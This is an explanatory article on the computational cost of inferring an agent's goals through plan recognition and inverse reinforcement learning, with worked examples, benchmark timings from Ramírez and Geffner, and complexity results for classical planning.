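# Why plan recognition and inverse reinforcement learning are computationally costly ways to infer an agent's goals

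## What does inferring an agent's goal require a computer to do?

Goal recognition is the task of inferring what an agent, such as a person, robot or program, is trying to achieve from its observed actions. In plan recognition, the observer looks for a goal, and a plan for reaching it, that would account for the actions. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer looks for a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, that the behaviour would maximise or nearly maximise. Both approaches assume that a goal explains some behaviour well if an agent with that goal would have behaved that way. To test a goal, the observer therefore has to work out what such an agent would do. This is the agent's own decision problem, or forward problem, and the observer usually has to solve it many times.

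Several kinds of observer want to infer an agent's goal while the agent is still acting. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition*, study homes that adapt to their occupants and have more ways to help if they recognise a goal early. The assistant in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) shares control with a person and updates its estimate of the person's target as the inputs come in. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that cooks beside a person and keeps a running estimate of the person's goal. People who oversee AI systems also need to infer the AI's goal as it acts, and Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, include detecting misalignments among the uses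 of real-time goal recognition.

### Goals, plans and rewards

The older literature uses "plan recognition" for more than one task. *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a conference tutorial by Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026), distinguishes these tasks by their inputs and outputs. Goal recognition takes a sequence of observations and returns a label, perhaps with a probability. Plan recognition takes the same kind of sequence and returns a structure, which can include the steps still to come and traditionally includes the goal. Suppose Alice, making breakfast, takes out a mug and grinds some beans. A goal recogniser returns "coffee", while a plan recogniser returns "coffee, beans ground, pouring still to do".

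In either case, the observer normally starts from a finite list of candidate goals. Meneguzzi and Pereira's *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* defines a goal recognition task as an ordinary planning task with a set of candidate goals instead of a single goal, plus a sequence of observations. Most work assumes that the true goal is on the list.

IRL, which has no such list, takes recorded behaviour, typically complete runs from start to finish, along with a model of the environment, and outputs a reward function. An algorithm may describe that function with a few adjustable numbers, but each number can take any value, so the possible answers form a continuum. Many of them fit the behaviour equally well, which is why *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision, and a reward of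 zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour because it makes all actions equally good.

### The forward problem

In a simple example, a hall is seven squares wide and five deep, with doors in the left corner, the middle and the right corner of the far wall. A person starts at the middle of the near wall and moves one square at a time, forward, back, left or right. Each step adds 1 to the length of the route.

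A planning problem describes this hall with facts, actions and costs. Facts are statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the person is on square 4", and a state is the set of facts that are true. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. Stepping left requires the square on the left to be free, and it makes the person's old position false and the new one true. The goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal, and an optimal plan is one with the lowest total cost. Here the optimal plan costs 4 for the middle door and 7 for either corner. A planner is a program that finds plans, and a planner call is one run of it on one problem.

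Classical planning assumes that every action has its intended effect. If the floor is slippery and one step in ten slides the wrong way, a fixed list of moves no longer guarantees arrival. A Markov decision process (MDP) handles such cases by specifying states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for acting in each state. Its solution is a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action (or the probabilities of its actions) in every state, including states the agent reaches by accident. A goal can be written as a reward function that gives −1 for every step until the person reaches the chosen door and 0 from then on.

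### From actions back to goals

Bayes' rule turns a model of how goals lead to actions into an estimate of the goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gives each candidate goal before seeing any actions. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would take the observed actions. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each candidate and then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

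Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed this calculation as a model of how people read one another's behaviour. Their agent is approximately rational. It tends to take the action with the lowest expected cost, but sometimes takes a worse one, with a probability that falls as the cost rises:

P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of reaching the goal if the agent takes that action now)

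An agent with a high β almost never errs, and its choices become more erratic as β falls. The same form is still in use, for example in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025).

In the hall, let β be about 0.69, so that every extra unit of cost halves an action's weight. The three doors start out equally likely, and the person's first step is to the left. (Behind is a wall, so the person could only have gone left, forward or right.)

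| Door | Cheapest route if the first step is left / forward / right | Likelihood of a step left | Prior × likelihood | Probability after the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 7 / 7 / 9 | 4/9 | 4/27 | 62% |
| Middle | 6 / 4 / 6 | 1/6 | 1/18 | 23% |
| Right | 9 / 7 / 7 | 1/9 | 1/27 | 15% |

If the left door is the goal, the weights of the three possible steps are 4 to 4 to 1, so a step to the left has a probability of 4/9. A second step to the left would raise the probability that the left door is the goal to 86%. A step forward would leave the probabilities of all three doors unchanged, because from that square it lies on a shortest route to every door.

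The multiplication in the table is easy. Most of the work is finding the nine route costs in the second column, each of which is the answer to a small planning problem. In an empty hall, anyone can find them by counting squares. If furniture is in the way, or the agent needs to fetch a key to open a locked door, the observer has to run a search to find each cost.

The observer cannot avoid this by looking only at the route the agent took. In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues asked 16 people to watch a dot move through a maze of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals. At various pauses, people rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each goal. The wall in the dot's way was solid in some mazes and had a gap in others. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, people gave the goal just beyond the gap a lower rating than when the dot made the same movements around a solid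 wall, because an agent bound for that goal would have taken the shortcut. An observer can draw this inference only after working out that the gap offered a shorter route. Baker and colleagues also tested a much simpler rule that used only the dot's latest movement. It makes similar predictions on many paths, but the model that best matched people's ratings used planning and allowed for an occasional change of goal.

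The likelihood is the term that takes the most computation. Wilken and colleagues write that probabilistic goal recognition amounts to estimating it, and *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) names it as the key challenge. In robotics, the computation can be prohibitive. A robot arm moves through a continuous space, and *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) points out that scoring every moment of a demonstration in this way would mean solving a nested planning problem for many partial trajectories and many hypotheses. Baker and colleagues call inverse planning "significantly more difficult than forward planning", partly for a different reason, which is that the observer may have a very large space of possible goals to search and needs strong prior knowledge to choose among those that fit.

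### Counting the work

A rough account of the cost has three factors:

total work ≈ goals or rewards tested × cost of one forward problem × number of repetitions

This estimate is rough because it assumes that every forward problem takes equally long to solve and ignores any work the observer can reuse from one to the next, but it does show where the time is spent. The best-known planner-based method, which Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner published in 2010, needs two planner calls for each candidate goal, and *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) still computes two optimal plans per goal. With 10 candidate goals, that makes 20 calls if the observer waits until it has seen all the actions. Vered and Kaminka note in *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (2017) that if the observations arrive one at a time, the observer has to solve both problems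 again after each one. For the same 10 goals, 30 observations then take 600 calls. Their own baseline needs one call per goal at the start and one more per goal for each observation, or 310 in all.

The number of candidate goals adds the least computation of these factors. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) describes the running time of its method as linear in that number, so doubling the number of goals doubles the number of calls. The calls for different goals are also independent, so an observer with ten processors can run ten at once. The computation needed to solve a single forward problem can grow far faster than linearly.

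The amount of computation IRL requires depends on how many reward functions the algorithm tries before it reaches an answer. Many methods solve a reinforcement learning problem for each one in an inner loop, and *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) attributes their heavy computation to this. The whole search may have to run again when new behaviour is observed.

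The timing of the computation matters as much as the amount. The observer must finish some computation at start-up, before it can interpret the first observation, and each new observation then requires more. In Vered and Kaminka's baseline, the observer computes the optimal plan from the starting point to each goal at start-up, because that plan does not depend on what the agent does. After each observation, it must compute a new plan to each goal from the agent's latest position.

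To infer goals in real time, an observer must finish each update before the next observation arrives, or before it has to act. Vered and Kaminka allowed their motion planner up to one second per call in tests of three-dimensional navigation. If the three doors stood in a building complicated enough to need that full second, and the observer made its three calls one after another, each update would take three seconds. A person who takes two steps a second would reach the left door, seven steps away, just as the observer finished processing the first step.

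The limit on start-up time is looser. Preparation can take hours or days if the observer knows the environment and the candidate goals that far ahead, and it can make each update very fast. For the empty hall, an observer could compute the length of the shortest route from each of the 35 squares to each door, 105 numbers in all, and then look them up as needed. The observer would have to redo this work if someone added a door or moved a wall. Elhadad and colleagues describe the same trade-off among existing recognisers: some train a policy for each goal in advance, often over millions of interactions with the environment, while others call a planner when the observations arrive, which keeps the user waiting.

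A recogniser that computes quickly can still be slow to identify the goal. Wilken and colleagues tested two planner-based recognisers on an invented case in which someone drinks two beers and then walks to the toilet. The domain was small enough for both methods to handle efficiently, but they rated the shower and the toilet as equally likely goals until the person reached the toilet. Up to that point, the walk fit both goals equally well. Drinking the beers did not affect the ratings because neither goal requires it.

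### What "hard" means

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the running time grows with the size of the input. Under polynomial growth, the time rises as a fixed power of the size. If it grows as n³, doubling n multiplies the time by eight. Under exponential growth, each additional item multiplies the time by a fixed factor. If it grows as 2ⁿ, going from 10 items to 20 makes the computation take 1,024 times as long. Planning is prone to exponential growth because each additional true-or-false fact can double the number of possible states. Ten facts allow 1,024 states, and thirty allow more than a billion, so a table of routes like the one for the hall soon becomes impossible to build.

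NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A Sudoku, for example, can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check (Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, 2026). A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow ranks this question, known as P versus NP, as the biggest open problem in mathematics (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

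PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. For some of these problems, even writing down a solution can take too long. For instance, the shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with thirty discs has more than a billion moves, although a description of the puzzle fits in a few lines.

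A problem can be NP-hard without requiring exponential time, and 3-SAT is now known to be an example. The task in 3-SAT is to choose true or false for each of n variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions on up to three variables each. Many researchers had assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially in n, a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. OpenAI had announced a refutation a day earlier. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, explains that such a result neither shows that P equals NP nor gives a practical shortcut for every difficult problem.

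Hardness results of this kind also concern the worst case. They rule out, or make very unlikely, a method that is fast on every input, but they don't establish how long a good program takes on the inputs people actually give it. Fortnow remarks that P and NP could turn out to be different while existing solvers go on working "just fine on the problems we actually care about". A hundred true-or-false facts allow about 10³⁰ states, too many for any computer to search one by one. A planner may still solve some problems of that size in moments, because a good estimate of the distance to the goal lets it skip nearly all of those states.

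## How does plan recognition work, and where does the time go?

Early plan recognition programs relied on a plan library, in which a designer had listed the ways an agent might pursue each goal. The programs looked for entries that fit the observed actions, which required no planning. But a handful of actions can fit a library in thousands of ways, and the programs spent their time sorting through them. Later methods instead call a planner for each candidate goal. They have far fewer explanations to compare and spend most of their time planning.

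### Plan libraries

Henry Kautz and James Allen published a general theory of library-based recognition in 1986, and Kautz worked it out in detail in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (1991). Two kinds of link join the actions in the library into a hierarchy. An "is a" link leads from a specific action to a more general one, so making spaghetti is linked to making noodles. A "has part" link leads from an action to one of its steps, so making a pasta dish is linked to making the noodles, making a sauce and boiling the noodles. The plans at the top of the hierarchy are the things agents do for their own sake, and the observer has to work out which of these are under way.

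Kautz's smallest example has four of them:

| Top-level plan | Steps |
| --- | --- |
| Go hiking | Go to the woods |
| Hunt | Get a gun, go to the woods |
| Rob a bank | Get a gun, go to a bank |
| Cash a cheque | Go to a bank |

Suppose the observer sees someone get a gun. The library lists getting a gun as a step in both hunting and robbing a bank, but it doesn't follow that anyone who gets a gun is doing one or the other. To conclude that, the observer has to assume that the library is complete, so that every step anyone takes belongs to some top-level plan listed in it.

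Next the person goes to a bank, which is a step in either robbing it or cashing a cheque. The two observations together still don't prove a robbery, because a hunter might need cash on the way to the woods. Kautz's rule is to prefer the explanation with the fewest top-level plans. A robbery explains both actions with one plan, whereas hunting and cashing a cheque are two, so the observer concludes that this is a robbery. If the observer knows that the person is not robbing the bank, the remaining explanation with the fewest plans is a hunting trip and a cheque.

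The rule doesn't account for how common each plan is, even though hunters with cheques to cash are presumably more common than bank robbers. Kautz acknowledges that a probabilistic method has a major advantage here, because it can treat some plans as more likely than others from the start.

### Why explanations multiply

For each observed action, Kautz's program searches upward through the library for every top-level plan that could contain the action, and records the alternatives in a graph. In the worst case the graph is exponentially larger than the library, but different paths to the top-level plans often share nodes, and in all of Kautz's examples the graph was smaller than the library. To check whether two observations could belong to the same plan, the program matches their graphs, which takes at most about as many steps as the product of the graphs' sizes.

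The worst growth comes from deciding which observations belong together. People interleave their plans, so an action may continue any plan already under way or begin a new one. Two actions can form one plan or two. Three actions allow five groupings: all together, all separate, or any one of the three on its own with the other two paired. If any group of actions could belong to one plan, there are 15 groupings of four actions, 52 of five and 115,975 of ten. (Kautz puts the worst case at the order of 2ⁿ for n observations, which would be about a thousand for ten, but the full count of groupings grows faster than that.)

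Kautz's program keeps groupings with more plans even while one with fewer fits, because a later observation can make a larger grouping as simple as any other explanation. Suppose the person with the gun, having been to the bank, now goes to the woods. A robbery still explains the first two actions, but the observer needs a second plan, such as a hike, to explain the third. Going hunting and cashing a cheque also explain all three actions with two plans. An observer who had discarded that pair after the visit to the bank would now miss an explanation as simple as the one it kept.

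Kautz suggests a stronger assumption, that each new action continues the plan the agent worked on most recently, if possible. The number of groupings then grows only in proportion to the number of observations. According to Kautz, all earlier plan recognition systems had made some version of this assumption. It suits an agent that does one thing at a time but is much less safe for one that switches between plans.

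### Which libraries are expensive

Some plan libraries allow many more explanations than others. *Assessing the Complexity of Plan Recognition* (Geib, 2004) counts the explanations that any complete algorithm must consider, given various properties of the library. An algorithm is complete if it never discards an explanation that might be right, so the count applies however the algorithm is implemented.

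Two properties of the plan library matter most in this analysis: how many actions can begin a plan, and how often the same action recurs across the library. If a plan has three steps in a fixed order, only the first can begin it, but if its steps can come in any order, all three can, and each is a possible sign that the plan has begun. Ordering constraints therefore reduce the computation needed for recognition, because they let the observer reject a plan when one of its later steps appears too early. Recurring actions increase the computation, because each recurrence is another place where an observation might fit.

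Computer security has both problems. Geib points out in *Using Lexicalized Grammars and Headedness for Approximate Plan Recognition* that nearly every attack on a network begins with scanning and probing. A scan is good evidence that someone is hostile, but weak evidence of whether they want to steal data, shut down a service or route traffic through the machine. Suppose, for illustration, that each scan opens a separate attack, which could be any of these three kinds. Ten scans then have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible explanations, and nothing the attacker has done so far distinguishes between them.

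Geib adds that researchers have mostly tested their programs on libraries with very few top-level goals, which hides how the running time grows with the number of goals. Everyday human behaviour tends to be hard for these programs because the observable actions are few compared with the goals they might serve, and because people pursue several goals at once. A parent at home, for example, may be doing the laundry, cleaning the house and watching the children, and no single goal explains all of it.

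In *SLIM*, Mirsky and Gal (2017) measured how running time grows with each observation, using a simulated library with five goals, 100 basic actions and 244 rules for breaking larger actions into smaller ones. They timed PHATT, a recogniser by Geib and Robert Goldman that keeps every possible hypothesis, on 100 sequences of nine actions each. Its average running time was 0.24 seconds at the first observation, 1.18 at the fifth and 9.48 at the ninth. Each of the last two observations roughly doubled the running time, and by the ninth there could be more than 10,000 hypotheses.

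PHATT is slow partly because it traces every action all the way up to a goal. If a baker takes out some eggs, the next step is to find a whisk whichever cake is on the way, but PHATT keeps a separate hypothesis for each recipe. Mirsky and Gal give the number of ways in which it may have to fit in a new observation as at most of the order of

(w × b)ʰ

where w is the number of unfinished steps in the current hypotheses, b is the largest number of alternative ways to carry out a step, and h is the depth of the deepest plan. Because depth is in the exponent, an extra level in the library can cost more than a few extra alternatives. If w × b is 6, going from four levels to five raises the figure from 1,296 to 7,776.

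Mirsky and Gal's own program, SLIM, builds only one level above each action and connects the pieces when it can. It took 0.16 seconds at the first observation and 4.45 at the ninth, about half of PHATT's time. But the number of hypotheses still grew exponentially, and SLIM saves time by not identifying the agent's ultimate goal. Identifying it requires a second stage, which is practical for the 100 most probable hypotheses but much slower for all of them. They could not run a third recogniser, SBR, on this library because translating the rules into its format would have produced 2²⁴ rules, nearly 17 million.

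A program of this kind cannot recognise a plan that its designer left out. Kautz accepted this restriction deliberately. A recogniser that could invent plans by chaining actions, using the effects of one to satisfy the preconditions of the next, would have infinitely many plans to consider, and Kautz had no way to control such a search. Planners chain actions in this way, and by the 2000s they did it well enough to be used for plan recognition.

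### Observations as extra goals

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with an ordinary planning description and a list of candidate goals. It assumes that the agent is perfectly rational and so follows an optimal plan. A candidate goal explains the observations if at least one of its optimal plans contains the observed actions in order. Other actions may come in between, so the observer need not have seen every action.

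A goal can have too many optimal plans to check one at a time. Ramírez and Geffner instead rewrite the planning problem so that a planner does the checking. For each observed action, they add a fact meaning "the agent has done this" and a copy of the action that makes the fact true. Each copy after the first has the previous observation's fact as a precondition, so the planner must keep the observations in order. The new facts become extra goals.

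For each candidate goal, the observer now compares the cost of the lowest-cost plan for that goal alone with the cost of the lowest-cost plan for that goal together with all the extra goals. If the two costs are equal, an agent with that goal could have done everything the observer saw while following a lowest-cost plan, so the goal stays on the list. If the second cost is higher, the observer removes the goal.

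Their worked example uses a single tower of six blocks, lettered S, T, A, R, E and Y from top to bottom. The agent can hold one block at a time, and lifting a block and setting it down cost 1 each, so moving a block costs 2. The agent wants a tower that reads "year", "yeast" or "tray" from top to bottom. The observer sees it lift T off A, later lift R off E, and later still pick T up from the table.

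To build "year", the agent can put S, T, A and R on the table and then stack A on R, E on A and Y on E. That is seven moves, or 14 actions. The first two observations fit this plan. The third does not, because "year" has no T, so the agent has no reason to pick T up again once it is on the table. In "yeast", T is the bottom block, and the shortest plan puts it on the table once and builds on top of it, so the agent has no reason to pick it up again there either. In "tray", T goes on top. The agent has to put it aside early to reach Y and pick it up again at the end, which is what the observer saw.

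| Word | Optimal cost | Optimal cost including the observations | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| year | 14 | more than 14 | ruled out |
| yeast | 14 | more than 14 | ruled out |
| tray | 14 | 14 | kept |

These are the costs that Ramírez and Geffner give. (Counting by hand gives 16 for "tray", since five blocks have to come off Y and three of them have to move a second time. The result is the same, because the test depends only on whether the observations raise the cost.)

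### Why optimal plans take so long

The second of the two planning problems for each goal can be easier than the first. Once the planner has computed that the minimum cost for "year" is 14, it only has to check whether a plan that includes the observations also costs 14. It can abandon any partial plan as soon as the cost so far plus a lower bound on the remaining cost exceeds 14.

Even with this saving, the optimal planner was slow. On versions of the blocks problem with about 20 candidate words, Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 program took an average of 1,192 to 1,416 seconds to produce its list of goals, depending on how many of the agent's actions it was given. In a navigation problem with about 11 possible destinations, it took more than half an hour (1,915 to 2,352 seconds).

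An optimal planner has to find a plan and rule out every alternative that might be better. A satisficing planner, which settles for any reasonably good plan, can stop as soon as it finds one. Ramírez and Geffner modified a satisficing planner to include as many of the observed actions as it could, and ran it once per goal. The blocks problems then took 8 to 24 seconds and the navigation problems about one second. In navigation, the faster method's list of goals agreed almost perfectly with the exact method's. In the blocks problems, the agreement was between 59% and 96%, measured as the number of goals on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

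A companion paper, *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016), shows how to translate a plan library into a planning problem. Every plan in a library is acceptable whatever its length, so Ramírez and Geffner set all the costs to zero. That makes every plan optimal, and the observer only has to check whether one fits the observations. They tested this on four small libraries of tactics for robot football, such as attacking from the front or falling back. An ordinary satisficing planner took 0.08 to 0.2 seconds on average to decide whether a library could account for a sequence of actions. The libraries were simple, but Ramírez and Geffner say they were no simpler than those in most of the literature.

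### From a yes or no to a probability

The 2009 test has no tolerance for mistakes. If the agent takes one unnecessary step and the observer sees it, the true goal fails the test. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a likelihood for use in Bayes' rule. Their new version compares the cheapest plan that complies with the observations with the cheapest plan that does not:

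Δ = cost of reaching G while complying with O − cost of reaching G while not complying with O

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−βΔ)

Here G is a candidate goal, O is the sequence of observations, and β plays the same part as in Baker and colleagues' model. The two probabilities must add up to 1, which gives

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

If complying and not complying cost the same, Δ is 0 and the likelihood is one half. The likelihood falls towards 0 as the extra cost of complying grows. If the agent can't reach the goal without complying, the likelihood is 1.

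In the hall with three doors, suppose the person's first step is forward. The 2009 test would keep all three doors, since a step forward lies on a shortest route to each of them. The new formula favors the middle door. A person heading for either corner could have started with a sideways step without lengthening the route, so Δ is 0 and the likelihood is 1/2. For the middle door, the straight route takes 4 steps and the shortest route that avoids this first step takes 6, so Δ is −2. With β at 0.69 as before, the likelihood is 4/5. If the doors start out equally likely, the probability is now 44% for the middle door and 28% for each corner.

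In Ramírez and Geffner's example, an agent walks on an 11-by-11 grid, starting in the middle of the bottom row, with six possible destinations, A to F. A step along a row or column has length 1 and a diagonal step has length √2. The agent wanders enough that its path doesn't fit an optimal (shortest) plan for any of the six, so the 2009 test would have rejected them all, including E, where the agent ends up.

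After six steps, reaching A while complying with the observed path costs 7 + 3√2, or about 11.24. Reaching A by a path that does not comply costs 1 + 5√2, about 8.07. The difference is about 3.17. For C, the difference is only 2(√2 − 1), about 0.83. If β is 1, the likelihoods are

P(O | A) = 1 / (1 + e^3.17) ≈ 0.04

P(O | C) = 1 / (1 + e^0.83) ≈ 0.30

With equal priors, C is therefore about seven and a half times as probable as A at this point, though neither is the true goal. C and D are the most probable goals after step 7, and E becomes clearly more probable than the others only after step 11.

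Two costs per goal are enough only because of an approximation. The exact likelihood of the observations is a sum over every plan the agent might be following, and there can be very many. Ramírez and Geffner keep only the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. Suppose four plans are tied for the lowest cost of reaching a goal, and only one of them includes the observed actions. An agent that chose among the four at random would produce the observations a quarter of the time, but the formula gives one half, because the best plan with the observed actions costs the same as the best plan without them. The approximation works well if the lowest-cost plans are much more likely than the rest and there are few ties.

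The 2010 version also needs no changes to the planner. It gives each observed action a marker that becomes true only if the agent has carried out the earlier observed actions in order. For each candidate goal, the planner then solves one problem in which the last marker must be true at the end and another in which it must be false. The observer can use the fastest planner that accepts these conditions in a goal. With |G| candidate goals, the observer makes 2|G| planner calls.

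### How long the calls took

Ramírez and Geffner timed the method on a two-processor 2.33 GHz Xeon computer with 8 GB of memory. They used an optimal planner, which had up to four hours, and a satisficing planner called LAMA, which they ran in two modes. In the time-limited mode, LAMA kept improving its plans until its time ran out, with a limit of 240 seconds per recognition problem. In the greedy mode, it stopped at the first plan it found.

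| Test domain | Average number of goals | Planner calls | Optimal planner (seconds) | Time-limited LAMA (seconds) | Greedy LAMA (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block Words | 20 | 40 | 1,184–2,100 | 228–242 | 53 |
| Intrusion Detection | 15 | 30 | 26–188 | 62–225 | 4–6 |
| Logistics | 10 | 20 | 121–1,072 | 215–247 | 4–8 |
| Grid with keys | 7.5 | 15 | 73–436 | 22–93 | 4–13 |
| Kitchen | 3 | 6 | 78–488 | 81 | 0.7–1.6 |
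| Campus | 2 | 4 | 0.7–1.6 | 1.0–1.8 | 0.7–0.8 |

Each reported time is the total for all planner calls in one recognition problem, averaged over 15 problems. The times are given as ranges because they varied with how many of the agent's actions the observer saw, from 10% to 100%. In Block Words, the optimal planner took 30 to 53 seconds per call on average, and greedy LAMA took about 1.3 seconds.

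The number of goals explains little of the variation in planning time. Kitchen has only three goals (breakfast, lunch and dinner), yet the optimal planner took up to 81 seconds per call. Intrusion Detection has five times as many goals, but the planner took at most about 6 seconds per call.

In Block Words, recognition was less accurate with the faster planners. With the optimal planner, the true goal was always among those rated most likely. With time-limited LAMA, this was true in 75% of problems when the observer saw a tenth of the actions, and in all of them when the observer saw more. With greedy LAMA, it was never true with a tenth of the actions, and true in only 73% of problems with all of them. This is probably because the method depends on a small difference between two large plan costs. If the greedy planner finds one plan that is two steps too long and another that is optimal,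 the error may be larger than the difference the observer is trying to measure. In Intrusion Detection, however, the true goal was among the most likely every time with all three planners.

Even with the optimal planner, the method could not always identify a single goal. When only a tenth of the actions in Block Words had been observed, there was so little evidence that an average of six words tied for first place after about twenty minutes of computation.

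These tests may also make the method look better than it is. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that virtually all recent recognisers use either this set of problems or one derived from it, and that planning programs generated the behaviour in both. An agent that plans differently could reach the same goal by a route the tests don't include. One of the paper's examples uses five different plans for building the same tower of blocks, with half the actions in each plan hidden. A recogniser based on landmarks, which are facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include, identified the tower from only one of the five.

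### Starting again after every action

The 2010 timings are for a single answer, but an observer who follows the agent as it acts needs a new answer after each observation. For example, an observer who sees every action of a 12-action Block Words plan, and starts afresh after each one, has to solve 12 × 40 = 480 planning problems. If each round took as long as in the 2010 tests, the total would be between four and seven hours with the optimal planner, about 48 minutes with time-limited LAMA and between ten and eleven minutes with greedy LAMA. Nobody measured these totals, and a modern computer would be faster. But if the agent took one action per second, greedy LAMA would have to run more than 50 times faster than it did in 2010 to keep up, and the optimal planner between about 1,200 and 2,100 times faster.

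Running the calls in parallel shortens each update, but the observer still has to wait for the slowest call. With 40 processors, the observer could work on all 40 problems at once, and greedy LAMA would come close to one update per second. The optimal planner would still need at least 30 to 53 seconds, the range of average times for a single call.

Researchers still treat this computing time as an obstacle. Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping*, describe the overhead of repeated planner calls as impractical for applications that need fast results. The method in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) combines a planner with a hierarchy of tasks much like a plan library, and it also needs two planner calls per goal. These planners often hit a time limit before they find any plan, which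 leaves the observer with no plan cost to put into the formula for that goal.

Its remedy is to use the planner to select which goals to examine. The observer first calls the planner for a plan that fits the observations and achieves any of the candidate goals. It removes that plan's goal from the list and calls the planner again, until it has K goals or the planner runs out of time. It then makes a second call, without the observations, for each of these K goals only. With 20 candidates and K set to 5, the observer makes at most 10 calls, compared with 40 for the full method. The planner first finds the goals with the shortest plans that fit the observations, and these may not be the most probable goals.

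*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) reports recent timings on similar problems for several recognisers that make no planner calls. The problems came from Blocks World and had about 20 candidate goals each, and the recognisers that the team ran itself used a 2 GHz Xeon processor. A landmark-based recogniser took 1.7 to 2.9 seconds per problem. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4, which just read the problem and the list of goals, took 16 to 18 seconds. Both are well below the 53 seconds that greedy LAMA needed in 2010, but the methods differ and hardware got faster over those 16 years, so the comparison doesn't show how long 40 planner calls would take today. When the recognisers saw every action, the true goal was among the landmark method's top choices in all of the problems and among GPT-5.4's in 77%.

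## What has been proved about how hard plan recognition is?

The timings in the last section belong to particular programs, and a better program might be faster. Proofs in complexity theory apply to every possible program. Plan recognition is hard partly because it involves planning, which is NP-hard and, in its general form, probably harder than any problem in NP. Planning is the common explanation, but it leaves out a separate difficulty. Inferring several goals at once is NP-hard even if the observer is given the probability of every action.

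### How hard is planning?

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a classical planning problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. STRIPS was an early planning program, and planners still use a version of its notation.

One half of the proof shows that a program can find out whether a plan exists using a modest amount of memory. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states, and a plan never needs to visit the same state twice, so if any plan exists, there is one with fewer than 2ⁿ actions. With 30 facts, that could be a billion actions, but the program can check for such a plan without writing it down. It guesses a halfway state, then checks whether the agent can get from the start to that state in half the actions, and from there to the goal in the other half. It splits each half in the same way. After 30 rounds of halving, each piece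 is at most one action long and easy to check. The program only has to remember the 30 or so halfway states it is currently considering, but it may have to try every state in every halfway position, which takes an enormous amount of time.

The other half shows that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Bylander describes a simple computer as a planning problem. The facts record which symbol is in each memory cell, which cell the computer is reading and what it will do next. Three actions carry out one step of the computation, and the goal is for the computer to accept its input. A plan exists exactly when the computer would accept, so a fast method for planning would give a fast method for every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Each action has at most two preconditions and two effects, so planning with very simple actions is as hard as planning in general.

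Tighter restrictions make planning easier, but how much easier depends on whether the planner only needs to find some plan (satisficing planning) or must be able to tell whether a plan with at most k actions exists (optimal planning).

| Restriction on the planning problem | Is there any plan? | Is there a plan with at most k actions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
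| At most two preconditions and two effects per action | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Actions make facts true but never false | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| One effect per action, and no action requires a fact to be false | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| No preconditions | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| At most one precondition per action, and a fixed number of facts in the goal | Polynomial | Polynomial |

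If actions can't make facts false, each useful action in a plan makes at least one new fact true, so a plan needs no more actions than there are facts. A plan that short can be checked quickly, which puts the problem in NP. The problem is still hard to solve because an action may require some fact to be false. Once the agent has made that fact true, it can no longer take that action, so it has to choose carefully which facts to make true.

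A slightly modified blocks world satisfies the restriction in the fourth row. Finding a plan is easy, because an agent can always put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. But finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, as Bylander notes, citing earlier proofs, and a recogniser that compares plan costs needs the shortest plan. Ramírez and Geffner's tests on blocks showed a wide gap between the optimal and greedy planners, which is consistent with these proofs, though the size of the gap could not have been derived from them.

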